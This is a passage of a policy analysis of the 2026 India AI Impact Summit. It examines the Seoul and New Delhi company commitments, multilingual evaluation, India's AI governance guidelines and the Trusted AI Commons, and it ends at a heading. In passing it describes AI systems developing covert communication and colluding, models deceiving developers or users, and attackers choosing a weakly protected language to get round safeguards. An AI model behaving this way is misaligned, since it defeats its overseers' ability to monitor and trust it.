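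Companies can also change their approach later, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. This is sensible because AI tests go out of date quickly. But it also allows a company to raise a threshold that its newest model is about to cross, and the company would not be in breach even if its published reasons were bad.

The exceptions to openness also allow companies to withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies are still expected to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The public may therefore be unable to check some promises that governments can.

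The companies also listed good practices that are much harder to test. They would "work toward" sharing information, invest in cybersecurity and give priority to research on AI's risks to society. A company could assign one employee or a thousand to any of these and still keep its word. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said governments would need to back it with regulation, Computer Weekly reported.

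### How well companies have kept the Seoul promises

Eight days after the Paris summit closed, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, released a report on the sixteen signatories. The group found that most had not kept every part of their promise. The press release, reproduced in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), singled out Mistral AI, Meta and xAI.

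An undated list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, names six signatories without a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Meta and xAI are not among them. METR also notes that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

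Three of the six companies without a framework are Chinese. Mistral, which is French, missed a deadline set for a summit in Paris. 01.AI and MiniMax were not among the original sixteen companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the government had added more organisations to the list of signatories by 7 February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen had kept their promise by the time of METR's list, not counting IBM's summary or Samsung's device framework.

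Some of these companies might argue that they had nothing to report because the commitments apply only to frontier models. A phone maker whose AI has to fit on a handset, for example, may never build one. That is a fair defence for not setting thresholds for particular models, but a weaker one for not publishing, which every signatory promised unconditionally to do.

The existing frameworks vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score only 54%, triple the median of about 18%. This suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, without waiting for new science.

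METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the policies share, including plans for testing models during training and before and after deployment, and for oversight from inside and outside the company. The policies also differ substantially. Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing solely on catastrophe. xAI and Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check than judgements but useful only if they measure the danger in question.

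Companies have also kept rewriting their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first dates from September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so at least one signatory was promising something it already did. Five of the nine, versions 3.0 to 3.4, have appeared since February 2026. Frequent revision could mean that a company is learning from its tests or loosening rules that have become inconvenient. Telling which requires comparing the thresholds in each version and checking whether a firm promise to stop has become a promise to consider stopping.

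No official body had the job of reviewing this record after the New Delhi summit. In *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, judged that the Seoul commitments had limited practical effect, with several frameworks still missing and uneven adherence to the promises on transparency and outside evaluation. But the commitments set a deadline, so critics can name the companies that missed it. They couldn't do that if the companies had only expressed support for safety.

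Some of the promises may also gain legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislation has begun to use such documents. A regulator may then expect a company to follow a framework it wrote voluntarily, which makes vague wording a more serious problem.

### The New Delhi commitments

Vaishnaw announced the second set of promises at the summit's opening ceremony, right after President Macron's speech. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced "two significant commitments" but read out four, the last two of which repeated parts of the second. The official list in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* presents the commitments as a separate document from the declaration that governments endorsed.

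In the first commitment, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", companies promised to publish statistics on how people use their systems, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework* (Kumar, 2026) explains that they can do so directly or through international collaborations. A company might report, for example, what share of conversations in a country concerned programming, schoolwork or farming, without revealing anyone's messages. The aim is to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, says the companies are to publish these statistics by the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

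The second commitment is "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". An evaluation is a test of how well a model performs, usually with a fixed set of questions called a benchmark. Companies promised to work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for languages and cultures that existing tests neglect. They can choose their own tools and methods, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

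The table compares the two sets of promises.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven that also signed in New Delhi: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. Nine that did not: G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI. Others joined later | Amazon, Anthropic, BharatGen, Cohere, Gnani AI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sarvam AI, Soket |
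| Main acts | Publish a safety framework; assess risks; set thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model that cannot stay below them | Publish usage statistics; strengthen tests across languages and contexts |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025, for the framework | Geneva summit, June 2027, for the statistics |
| Clear breach | No framework, or a change to it without public reasons | No statistics |
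| Hard to judge | Whether thresholds and protections are adequate | Whether tests have become stronger |
| Severe risks | The main subject | Not covered |

The New Delhi names come from The Asia Group, which lists eleven companies, though some accounts give a total of 13. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists only nine, leaving out Amazon and Cohere. Vaishnaw called twelve leaders to the stage by their first names. These differences are a problem because a commitment first needs named parties, and a company missing from some lists has an easy excuse for doing nothing.

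The promise on usage data is about as testable as the promise to publish a safety framework, since a company that publishes nothing by June 2027 will have broken its word. But even a single chart of worldwide use would probably satisfy it, although a labour ministry would need annual figures for its own country, broken down by occupation.

The promise on evaluation is much harder to break. The signatories promised to "strengthen" evaluation but set no starting point for measuring improvement, no minimum number of languages and no deadline. A company that added one benchmark in Hindi could say it had complied.

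### Follow-up before Geneva

The usage deadline falls in June 2027, so no company can have missed it yet. At least one signatory, Microsoft, was publishing figures of this kind before it signed. Two days before the announcement, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026) cited Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report, which put usage in the Global North at roughly twice the level in the Global South and found that the gap was growing. The Indian government wanted this sort of evidence, and Microsoft could meet the first commitment largely by continuing to publish it.

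Companies also had some work on languages under way. The Asia Group lists an Anthropic project on locally relevant evaluations with three Indian partners, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, whose courtroom transcription software is also in the Global AI Impact Commons. Cohere's research arm launched models that cover more than 70 languages, and Sarvam AI launched two for 22 Indian languages. But a model's ability to write in a language doesn't show that it writes accurately in it. Only the Anthropic project clearly bears on the second commitment, and its value will depend on whether the results become public.

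Companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. The G7 created the Hiroshima process in 2023, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the reporting. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes a common, voluntary format for disclosing how organisations govern AI and manage its risks. If companies use it for the New Delhi commitments, readers could find their language tests and safety practices in the same place.

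The reporting format was changing as companies took on the new commitments. The OECD was preparing a second version in March 2026, and the G7 updated the framework at a ministerial meeting in May. The G7 leaders did not mention the framework in their texts afterwards, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Companies have less reason to fill in a voluntary form carefully if no senior official reads it, though a reporting system can work without attention from presidents and prime ministers.

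*Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes plans by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, to track the promises from New Delhi and earlier summits until the Geneva meeting. The nonprofit also plans to hold regular calls with its partners about the next summit's goals. This work would partly make up for the summits' lack of a permanent secretariat. An outside group cannot make a company hand over test results, though it can publish a list of missing documents.

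### Retreat or addition

IAPS calls the New Delhi commitments a retreat from those made in Seoul. In 2024 companies promised to define intolerable risk and to stop if they could not stay below it, whereas in 2026 they promised statistics and language tests. Global Government Forum quoted the ministry as mentioning "risks associated with technological change", but the passage is about jobs and skills, so the phrase most naturally means unemployment and outdated training.

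*World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the official commitments companies signed in New Delhi made no overt mention of the earlier summits' efforts on AI risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be only a couple of years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that AI matching human abilities in general could arrive within five years. Altman also proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Companies were evidently willing to discuss severe risk at the summit, which makes its omission from the commitments more striking.

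The new commitments can reasonably be seen as an addition instead. Nobody cancelled the Seoul promises, and a company can publish usage data while keeping its thresholds. Brookings holds that safety continued after New Delhi as practical work on testing and standards, which a summit does not need to announce again each year. Several of the companies also made new safety pledges in Washington and Paris later in 2026. IAPS itself found that the Seoul commitments had limited practical effect, so New Delhi cannot have undone much.

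The New Delhi promises are better described as an addition to the companies' obligations than as a retreat from them. All seven foreign companies on The Asia Group's list had signed in Seoul, and they left New Delhi with more promises than before. The summit's own role did shrink, because voluntary promises depend on someone asking about them, and the summits are the only regular occasion when the companies that made these promises face the governments that received them. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit. A year later, the heads of several leading developers stood on one stage with the Indian prime minister, and the host used the occasion to announce different promises.

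India also had a chance to extend the Seoul commitments to companies that were not among the original signatories, such as Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Their models were probably well behind the frontier, so the thresholds would have restricted them little at first. By signing early, they would have accepted rules before they had a dangerous product to defend. Their signatures would also have made the commitments look less like an arrangement between Western governments and large foreign companies, a concern that India's supporters often raise about AI safety.

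The usage pledge could help a little towards the binding agreements that Stuart Russell told Nolan he hoped for, because companies and governments would get used to exchanging information by a fixed date. But aggregated data on jobs would reveal almost nothing about severe misuse. A few dozen people seeking help with a weapon would be too few to notice among a billion conversations, and a model's attempts to deceive its users would not appear under any occupation.

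### What multilingual testing adds to safety

The second commitment could do more for safety than its place in an "impact" document suggests. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it a massive step forward after years of advocacy by researchers and civil society groups. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, work much better in some of the world's roughly 7,000 languages than in others.

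Existing tests measure these differences poorly. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research review that found that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Many tests are translated from English, so they can leave out the questions that local people ask. For example, a health benchmark written for a Western country may have little on tuberculosis, which is far more common in India. A model could score well on an Indian-language translation of that benchmark and still be of little use to a patient with a persistent cough.

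The setting can be as important as the language. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a service that provides information on reproductive health in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. General questions in Tagalog would show whether the model understood the language, but to find out whether the service was safe, testers would need questions on reproductive health that reflected the obstacles and attitudes women there encounter.

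Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that brings the public into decisions about technology, worked with India's community health workers to build a set of tests called Samiksha. The health workers know how people look for medical information and why they sometimes fail to get it. They told the developers which terms patients use and how long an answer patients want, information that a translated benchmark would not have contained.

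These are mostly tests of reliability, and wrong medical advice is harmful even though it is not a frontier risk. The same method also applies to severe risks. Developers use examples to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and more examples to check the result. If nearly all of these are in English, good results show only that the safeguard works in English. The model may have learned to recognise a dangerous idea in any language, or something closer to the typical wording of dangerous English requests. A developer can find out which only by testing in other languages.

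A weak safeguard in one language could lead to harm anywhere, including among people who don't speak it. Translation is easy, so someone who wanted to misuse a model could choose whichever language its developer had protected least. A government that cares mostly about catastrophic misuse therefore has its own reason to support tests in Hausa or Bengali, and countries whose languages developers have neglected could offer expertise that frontier companies lack.

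Companies arguably committed to such tests in Seoul, where they promised that their risk assessments would consider the context in which they deploy a model and how well their protections work. A company that sells a chatbot across India and checks its safeguards only in English has not done this. Companies could run the missing tests to meet the New Delhi commitment, but they could also meet it by asking models about crops and court records, without testing any safeguards.

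Bhatia and colleagues worry that the commitment could become a "box-checking exercise". They want local experts and speakers to help design models and tests and then carry out evaluations themselves, and they want companies to publish detailed results regularly. Others could check this vague promise if a company named its languages, recorded its starting scores and repeated the same tests before Geneva. Bhatia and colleagues also call for evaluators who are independent of the companies. Some developers already give researchers access to their models, but they choose who gets it. Companies could change this with little effort by promising not to threaten legal action against people who test their models in good faith, as many software companies already do for researchers who look for security flaws.

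## AI safety work in New Delhi outside the declaration

The New Delhi declaration does not use the word "safety", but an Indian government committee had written about the subject at length three months before the summit, in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee and later the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, which borrowed some of the committee's principles.

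### What the Indian government means by AI safety

The committee reviewed more than 2,500 public comments on an earlier draft and settled on seven principles. It called them "sutras", a name also used for the summit's three themes, which are separate. Under one principle, "Innovation over Restraint", India should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal. Under another, which combines safety with resilience and sustainability, systems should be able to detect anomalies and warn people early.

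The guidelines sort AI's risks into six groups.

| Risk | Examples in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data, misleading inputs to AI in critical infrastructure |
| Bias and discrimination | An employment decision that relies on inaccurate data |
| Lack of transparency | Building a system with someone's personal data without consent |
| Systemic risk | Disruption from market concentration or geopolitical instability |
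| Loss of control | AI systems that disrupt public order and safety |
| National security | Disinformation, cyberattacks on infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons |

Loss of control and national security come closest to frontier risk. None of the examples involves chemical or biological weapons, although India had signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which treats AI help with such weapons as a severe risk.

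In a separate passage on loss of control, the committee says advanced systems might develop covert ways of communicating and work together in ways that people did not intend. Its main remedy is to have a person who can review and override an AI system at critical decision points. Where people are too slow to do this, as in high-speed trading, it suggests automatic circuit breakers. It also wants regular testing, audit trails and reporting in critical sectors.

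These measures suit a system that is already doing a known job. For example, an electricity company could require an engineer to approve any AI decision to cut power to a district. The same rule would do little about a model that deceived its developer during testing. The committee's recommendations also set no level of danger at which a developer should stop. That gap follows from India's general approach of regulating the uses of AI through each sector's existing regulator, rather than regulating the underlying technology.

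The committee also wanted India to assess risk from empirical evidence of harm. It proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report problems without fear of penalties. This should work well for deepfakes or biased hiring, because cases are common and can be counted. The database would have no entries for a catastrophe that has never happened, so officials would have to judge that risk by other means. The scenario planning and simulation exercises the committee recommended could help, but the guidelines do not specify what should follow if an exercise goes badly.

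The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It preferred existing laws and voluntary measures, with incentives such as official certification for companies that adopted the measures. It thought some of these measures might later become compulsory. The committee also favoured "techno-legal" methods, which build legal requirements into software. For example, an Indian data-sharing system uses digital tokens to record a person's consent, and developers could adapt it so that models trained only on data with a valid token. The committee admitted that this would have little effect on what a model did after training. Techno-legal methods work best for rules that programmers can state exactly, and they cannot yet do this for a rule against an AI deceiving its operators.

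Official summaries of the guidelines differ in how much prominence they give loss of control. In December 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) listed bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of AI's risks. The bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), published the day before the summit opened, included loss of control and the recommendation to require human oversight in critical sectors.

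### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The committee assigned much of the technical work to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw had announced in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects. Their research was to use Indian datasets and reflect the country's social and linguistic diversity. The committee later wanted the institute to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It would advise regulators but have no enforcement powers.

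The government's choice of projects shows its early priorities. In October 2025 it announced five projects from the second round of a programme that had already selected eight (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Three concerned deepfakes and AI forensics, one gender bias in farming tools, and one the security of generative AI. These are real problems in India, but none of the five was about loss of control.

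It is unclear to what extent the institute is operating. The guidelines call it "recently established", yet the government's February summary lists it among the institutions the guidelines recommend establishing. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the summit that Kenya was the only developing country in the international group of safety institutes. If so, India had not yet joined the group, although the committee wanted it to.

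A little over seven months later, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world. These accounts are compatible if India has a network of funded research projects under the institute's name but still lacks a central laboratory that can test frontier models.

### The Safe and Trusted AI working group

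Ravindran led the working group with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Its members were governments and international organisations, with no companies. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), an interview that Carnegie India published in June, he recalled that the chairs never disagreed about the substance of the group's two products. They agreed from the first day that regulation should not stifle AI adoption. This agreement made the work easier, but it also made a demanding text on frontier models unlikely.

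The first product was originally called the "AI Safety Commons". It still had that name in the programme for CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), a meeting at IIT Madras on 11 December 2025. The planned speakers included staff from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier AI. By 10 February, when EU governments had a full draft of the declaration, the name was "Trusted AI Commons". Ravindran later defended the wider term, arguing that AI should be safe and that people should also see it as safe.

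The Commons is a planned open collection of resources for checking AI systems. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian research centre, lists evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, ways of reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose Tanzania's government wants to buy software that helps decide who receives a benefit. Its officials could find a fairness test in the Commons, adapt it to Swahili and try it on the software before buying. CPPR considers such access a real gain for countries with few testing resources of their own.

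An open collection is less suitable for tests of the most severe risks. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information, so it cannot simply go on a public website. The Commons could still hold general methods for red-teaming, or tests of whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English.

India is to host a small secretariat for the Commons, and an informal steering group is to meet twice a year. Contributors will be volunteers. Ravindran said the Commons had not received enough money to develop new tools, so it would begin by collecting existing ones and making them easier to find. He hoped that once people used it, funders would pay for research into the gaps it revealed.

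At the summit, the OECD joined Mozilla, Mistral AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and others in asking developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March. The OECD would add the best ones to a catalogue it already ran, and the submissions would also inform the Commons. In June, four months after the summit, Ravindran was still promising an announcement "soon", so the Commons was not in public use.

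The group's second product, the guidance note on AI governance, lists issues that a national AI policy should address, including training and access to computing power as well as regulation. Each country decides what to do about them, and Ravindran offered India's guidelines as one example. He thought almost none of the countries that supported the note would have done so if it had been prescriptive. The list may be useful to a ministry starting from nothing, but it contains no requirements for frontier developers.

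Singh and Ravindran report that 22 countries endorsed the guidance note, while CPPR reports that 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed the Commons. These may be the same supporters, since the declaration refers to the Commons and "its voluntary guidance note", but IndiaAI presents the two as separate documents. CPPR names Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK among the Commons' supporters. Nigeria is not on the declaration's list of endorsers. The United States endorsed the declaration but not the Commons.

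### Frontier risk in reports, speeches and side events

Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report 2026 at the summit. The report continues the scientific assessment that governments at Bletchley Park asked him to lead, but the declaration does not mention it.

Two of the Indians most involved in the summit's safety work had reservations about the report. According to Digital Watch's record of the session, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission accepted that the report identified the risks of frontier models, but said governments also needed technical tools to detect and address those risks, including benchmarks in languages other than English.

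Ravindran disagreed more deeply, recommending the report's previous edition and saying he disagreed with many things in the current one. He also named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in AI safety. In his view, a summit in the Global South should not begin with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk" when AI could improve basic health care and education. He gave no basis for the figure, though his argument depends heavily on it. A poor country could reasonably leave the subject to others if the risk were one in a million, but not if it were one in a hundred, because its own citizens would be among the victims.

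AI Safety Connect brought policymakers and companies together on frontier safety. LatestLY reported that at an industry evening it held with DGA Group, Miailhe described a gap between what people in the field hoped to accomplish and what they could. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, an Indian government blog post, covers a session where ministers discussed how to avoid remaining "rule-takers". It starts from the premise that frontier capabilities are advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern them. That premise is much closer to the Bletchley Declaration than anything in the New Delhi text is.

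Among company executives, Altman and Hassabis forecast very capable AI within a few years, and Altman called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors can enter a site because a government has agreed to let them in. An AI agency would need similar consent, first of all from the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, so Altman's proposal had little chance of being adopted soon.

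Researchers in developing countries also launched their own organisation, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, on 20 February. It was described in the session's title as an "AI safety research network". Its five founders include Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, argued that civil society groups work close to where people use AI and can find risks that laboratory tests miss.

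Other speakers gave examples of dangers that would not appear in a test of whether a model can write malicious code. Rachel Sibande, of the Gates Foundation, described a local-language phrase for a pregnant woman whose waters have broken, which translates literally as "thrown away water". An AI health adviser that took it literally could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, warned that a farming assistant with a male voice might increase the risk of violence against women in some households.

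The network planned five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to improve incident reporting
- advice for governments on buying AI
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on labour markets
- tests of AI tools for health workers

The advice on buying AI may give governments the most influence over companies, since a ministry can make testing a condition of a contract. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that companies faced "no penalty" for being unsafe. Losing a government contract would be a penalty. None of the five projects deals directly with weapons or loss of control, but people who have learned to test a health chatbot independently have some of the skills needed to test a frontier model's safeguards.

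### What governments adopted, funded or followed up

Ravindran rejected the view that the summit sidelined safety. He estimated that more than 60% of its events and discussions dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That category is broad enough to include a session on cheaper processors, so the figure is weak evidence of how much attention safety received. He also cited the companies' New Delhi commitments, though he said the process had not gone as planned when two companies declined to sign.

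A better measure is what governments did with the safety work.

| Item | Government support | Funding and follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI Commons | 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed it | Too little money for new tools; not yet public in June 2026 |
| Guidance note | 22 countries endorsed it | Each country decides whether to use it |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No mention in the declaration | Indian officials wanted more practical tools |
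| AI Safety Connect events | Officials attended | No agreed text for governments to carry out |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | The IndiaAI Mission supported it, but no state formally backs it | Five projects planned for the first year |
| Altman's international agency | No mention in the declaration | No government took it up at the summit |

Of the safety work on the summit's programme, governments adopted only the Commons and the guidance note, which placed the fewest demands on frontier developers. The items that dealt most directly with severe risk remained talks, reports and proposals, so governments agreed to do almost nothing about frontier risk.

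India's clearest action on a frontier risk since the summit followed Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations could use the restricted model to find and repair flaws in important software. Ravindran said in June that people had not expected a model to discover and exploit such flaws on its own. He was also troubled that India had to rely on another country's technology to defend itself, and thought governments would come to negotiate access with each other.

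By July, India was talking to the United States about access to the project, according to S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that he wanted to test the country's critical digital systems and estimated that existing models could do 60–70% of the work in the meantime. By October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had access to Mythos and was running trials with limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). This was practical work on a severe risk, but India pursued it with the United States and not through the Commons or any other product of the summit.

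Kirti Vardhan Singh, the minister of state, said at the United Nations in July that the summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse, IANS reported. The declaration mentions none of them, although India's guidelines call for human oversight.

The guidelines were under pressure by the autumn. In September, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described a renewed debate, after several incidents involving AI agents, over whether India needed binding oversight and independent testing. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The committee had based its advice against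 a separate AI law on the risks it saw in 2025, before those developments.

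## Whether India adapted, disputed or replaced the safety agenda

Indian officials worked on AI safety before and after the summit, but the declaration they negotiated left the subject out. International relations researchers study such cases in terms of norms, or shared expectations about how governments and others should behave. At Bletchley Park and in Seoul, governments and companies set out the norm at issue here, which is that frontier AI developers and the governments with authority over them should look for severe dangers and keep them within limits.

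This norm was still young in 2026. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) describes a common test, under which a norm is established once about a third of all states accept it, including those whose cooperation is essential. The 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park included the United States, Britain and China, but they were only about 15% of the UN's 193 members. Governments can drop a norm more easily at this stage than after most of the world has accepted it.

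### Ways of changing a norm

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Amitav Acharya, a scholar of Asian regional politics, tried to explain why some foreign ideas take hold in a region while others fail. He borrowed his answer from historians of Southeast Asia. Early rulers there adopted the Hindu idea of a universal sovereign because it strengthened their authority, but they kept older local beliefs about a ruler's innate spiritual energy. Acharya calls this process localisation, in which local actors rework a foreign norm to fit their own beliefs and practices but keep its core.

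He describes a typical sequence. People first resist the norm because they fear it will undermine existing institutions. Then respected local figures, whom nobody regards as agents of a foreign power, argue that the norm could strengthen those institutions. They attach it to a similar local norm ("grafting") and remove the parts that do not fit ("pruning"). Finally they create new bodies or practices, and the local tradition may gain recognition abroad.

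Acharya tested the idea on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which received two foreign proposals in the 1990s. One, based on a European norm of common security, led ASEAN to hold formal security talks and take the central role in a new security institution for the wider region. The other would have loosened the rule against interfering in members' internal affairs. It produced only weak policy instruments because the rule was too important to ASEAN's identity for members to weaken it.

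Acharya's *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011) examines how weaker states make their own rules to protect their autonomy when stronger states dominate or neglect them. In norm subsidiarity, a state writes a norm and offers it to others, whereas in localisation it adapts an outside norm for use at home.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann divide open disputes over a norm into those about its application and those about its validity. Governments argue about application when they accept a norm but disagree about when it applies or what it requires. After a tropical storm hit Myanmar and the country's military rulers refused foreign aid, France's foreign minister invoked the "responsibility to protect", the norm that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Other governments disagreed, and the argument made it clearer that the norm did not generally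 cover natural disasters. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think disputes over application can strengthen a norm.

A dispute over validity is more dangerous, because governments reject the obligation itself. Members of the International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and by the end of the decade it had stopped. Opponents later moved from arguing about how the ban applied to questioning the ban itself, which weakened it. *International Norm Disputes*, a book comparing six cases that include the slave trade and the prohibition of torture, also concludes that disputes over validity are more dangerous than disputes over application. In its modern cases, governments began to challenge a norm's validity partly because they thought the institutions behind it had unfair procedures.

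These theories suggest different evidence to look for in New Delhi.

| What India may have done | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Adapted the norm (localisation) | Indian advocates, new instruments suited to local needs, and limits on severe danger still in place |
| Written its own norm (subsidiarity) | New rules that answer domination or neglect by stronger states, offered to other countries |
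| Disputed its application | Arguments about which developers, models or countries the norm covers |
| Disputed its validity | A denial that governments or companies have such an obligation |
| Replaced it | A different purpose takes over the same forum, and the old obligation disappears |

### The tests applied to the summit's products

The safety working group comes closest to localisation. Ravindran, who led it, was a credible local advocate who did not need a foreign government's authority. The group planned the Trusted AI Commons, a new instrument whose tools "all can access and adapt to their contexts", in the words of the AI Impact Summit Declaration (2026). India had also set up an AI safety institute that would use Indian datasets. India's domestic guidelines paired the foreign concern about loss of control with a familiar remedy, a person who can overrule the machine.

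But Acharya holds that pruning must leave the norm's core attributes intact. The working group kept the testing of AI systems and dropped any limit on how dangerous a model may be. It went beyond localisation if that limit is the core of the frontier-safety norm, but localised the norm successfully if the core is only that people should test AI and make it safe for those it affects. The Seoul texts support treating the limit as the core, since ministers there planned thresholds and companies promised to stop if they could not stay below their own.

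The companies' pledge on languages is a similar case. Developers already tested their models for dangers, and in New Delhi they promised to extend testing to neglected languages. The pledge, as quoted by Global Government Forum, aimed at the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". India thus used a method from the safety agenda for a different purpose, its own concern with access. Because the Seoul promises remained in force, the pledge added to the older norm without adapting it.

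The declaration is better described as replacing the safety agenda than as adapting or disputing it. The signatories drew on some Indian ideas, but used them to support access to AI. They took the Sanskrit phrase for "the world is one family" as the inspiration for making AI resources affordable, and opened the preamble with another Sanskrit phrase about the welfare of all. The section on secure AI has no such local framing, and it contains no argument about which models or countries the frontier norm should cover. The rest of the text is only partly Indian in character, since IAPS found that much of its language came from earlier UN resolutions.

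The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI has some features of norm subsidiarity. India was responding to neglect, because a few countries control most of the resources for building AI, and it offered the Charter to other countries. But the Charter contains few rules, and India was less of an outsider than the states Acharya had in mind. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-chaired the Paris summit, although the governments that discussed model testing in 2023 had left it out of their group.

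That exclusion could weaken the norm. If perceived unfairness encourages governments to attack a norm's validity, a safety agenda that a small group writes for everyone else is vulnerable. A larger role for India and other developing countries could make the norm more secure, provided they used that role to discuss severe risk.

### Who disputed the norm openly

Indian officials mostly argued about priorities. Ravindran's objection to starting from existential risk appears to be about how to apply the norm that frontier developers should limit severe dangers, because a country can put hospitals first and still support that norm. But if the risk were as small as the figure he gave, there would be little reason for the norm anywhere. Abhishek Singh's remark that the worst had not come true raises the same problem. Neither man said that developers should be free to ignore severe risks.

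Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, challenged the norm's validity most plainly. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that policy focused on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also said that "risk-focused obsessions", among which he named climate and equity, become excuses for central control. On this view, a government does harm by making severe risk the centre of its AI policy, so his objection is to the norm itself and not only to how it is applied.

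Kratsios welcomed the summits' progress from safety to action to impact but doubted that it was much more than "cosmetic". His attack on equity also applied to India's agenda of fairer access to AI. The American and Indian governments agreed that AI should spread quickly, but Kratsios wanted it to spread through exports of American technology, while India wanted shared resources as well.

### Where the theories fit badly

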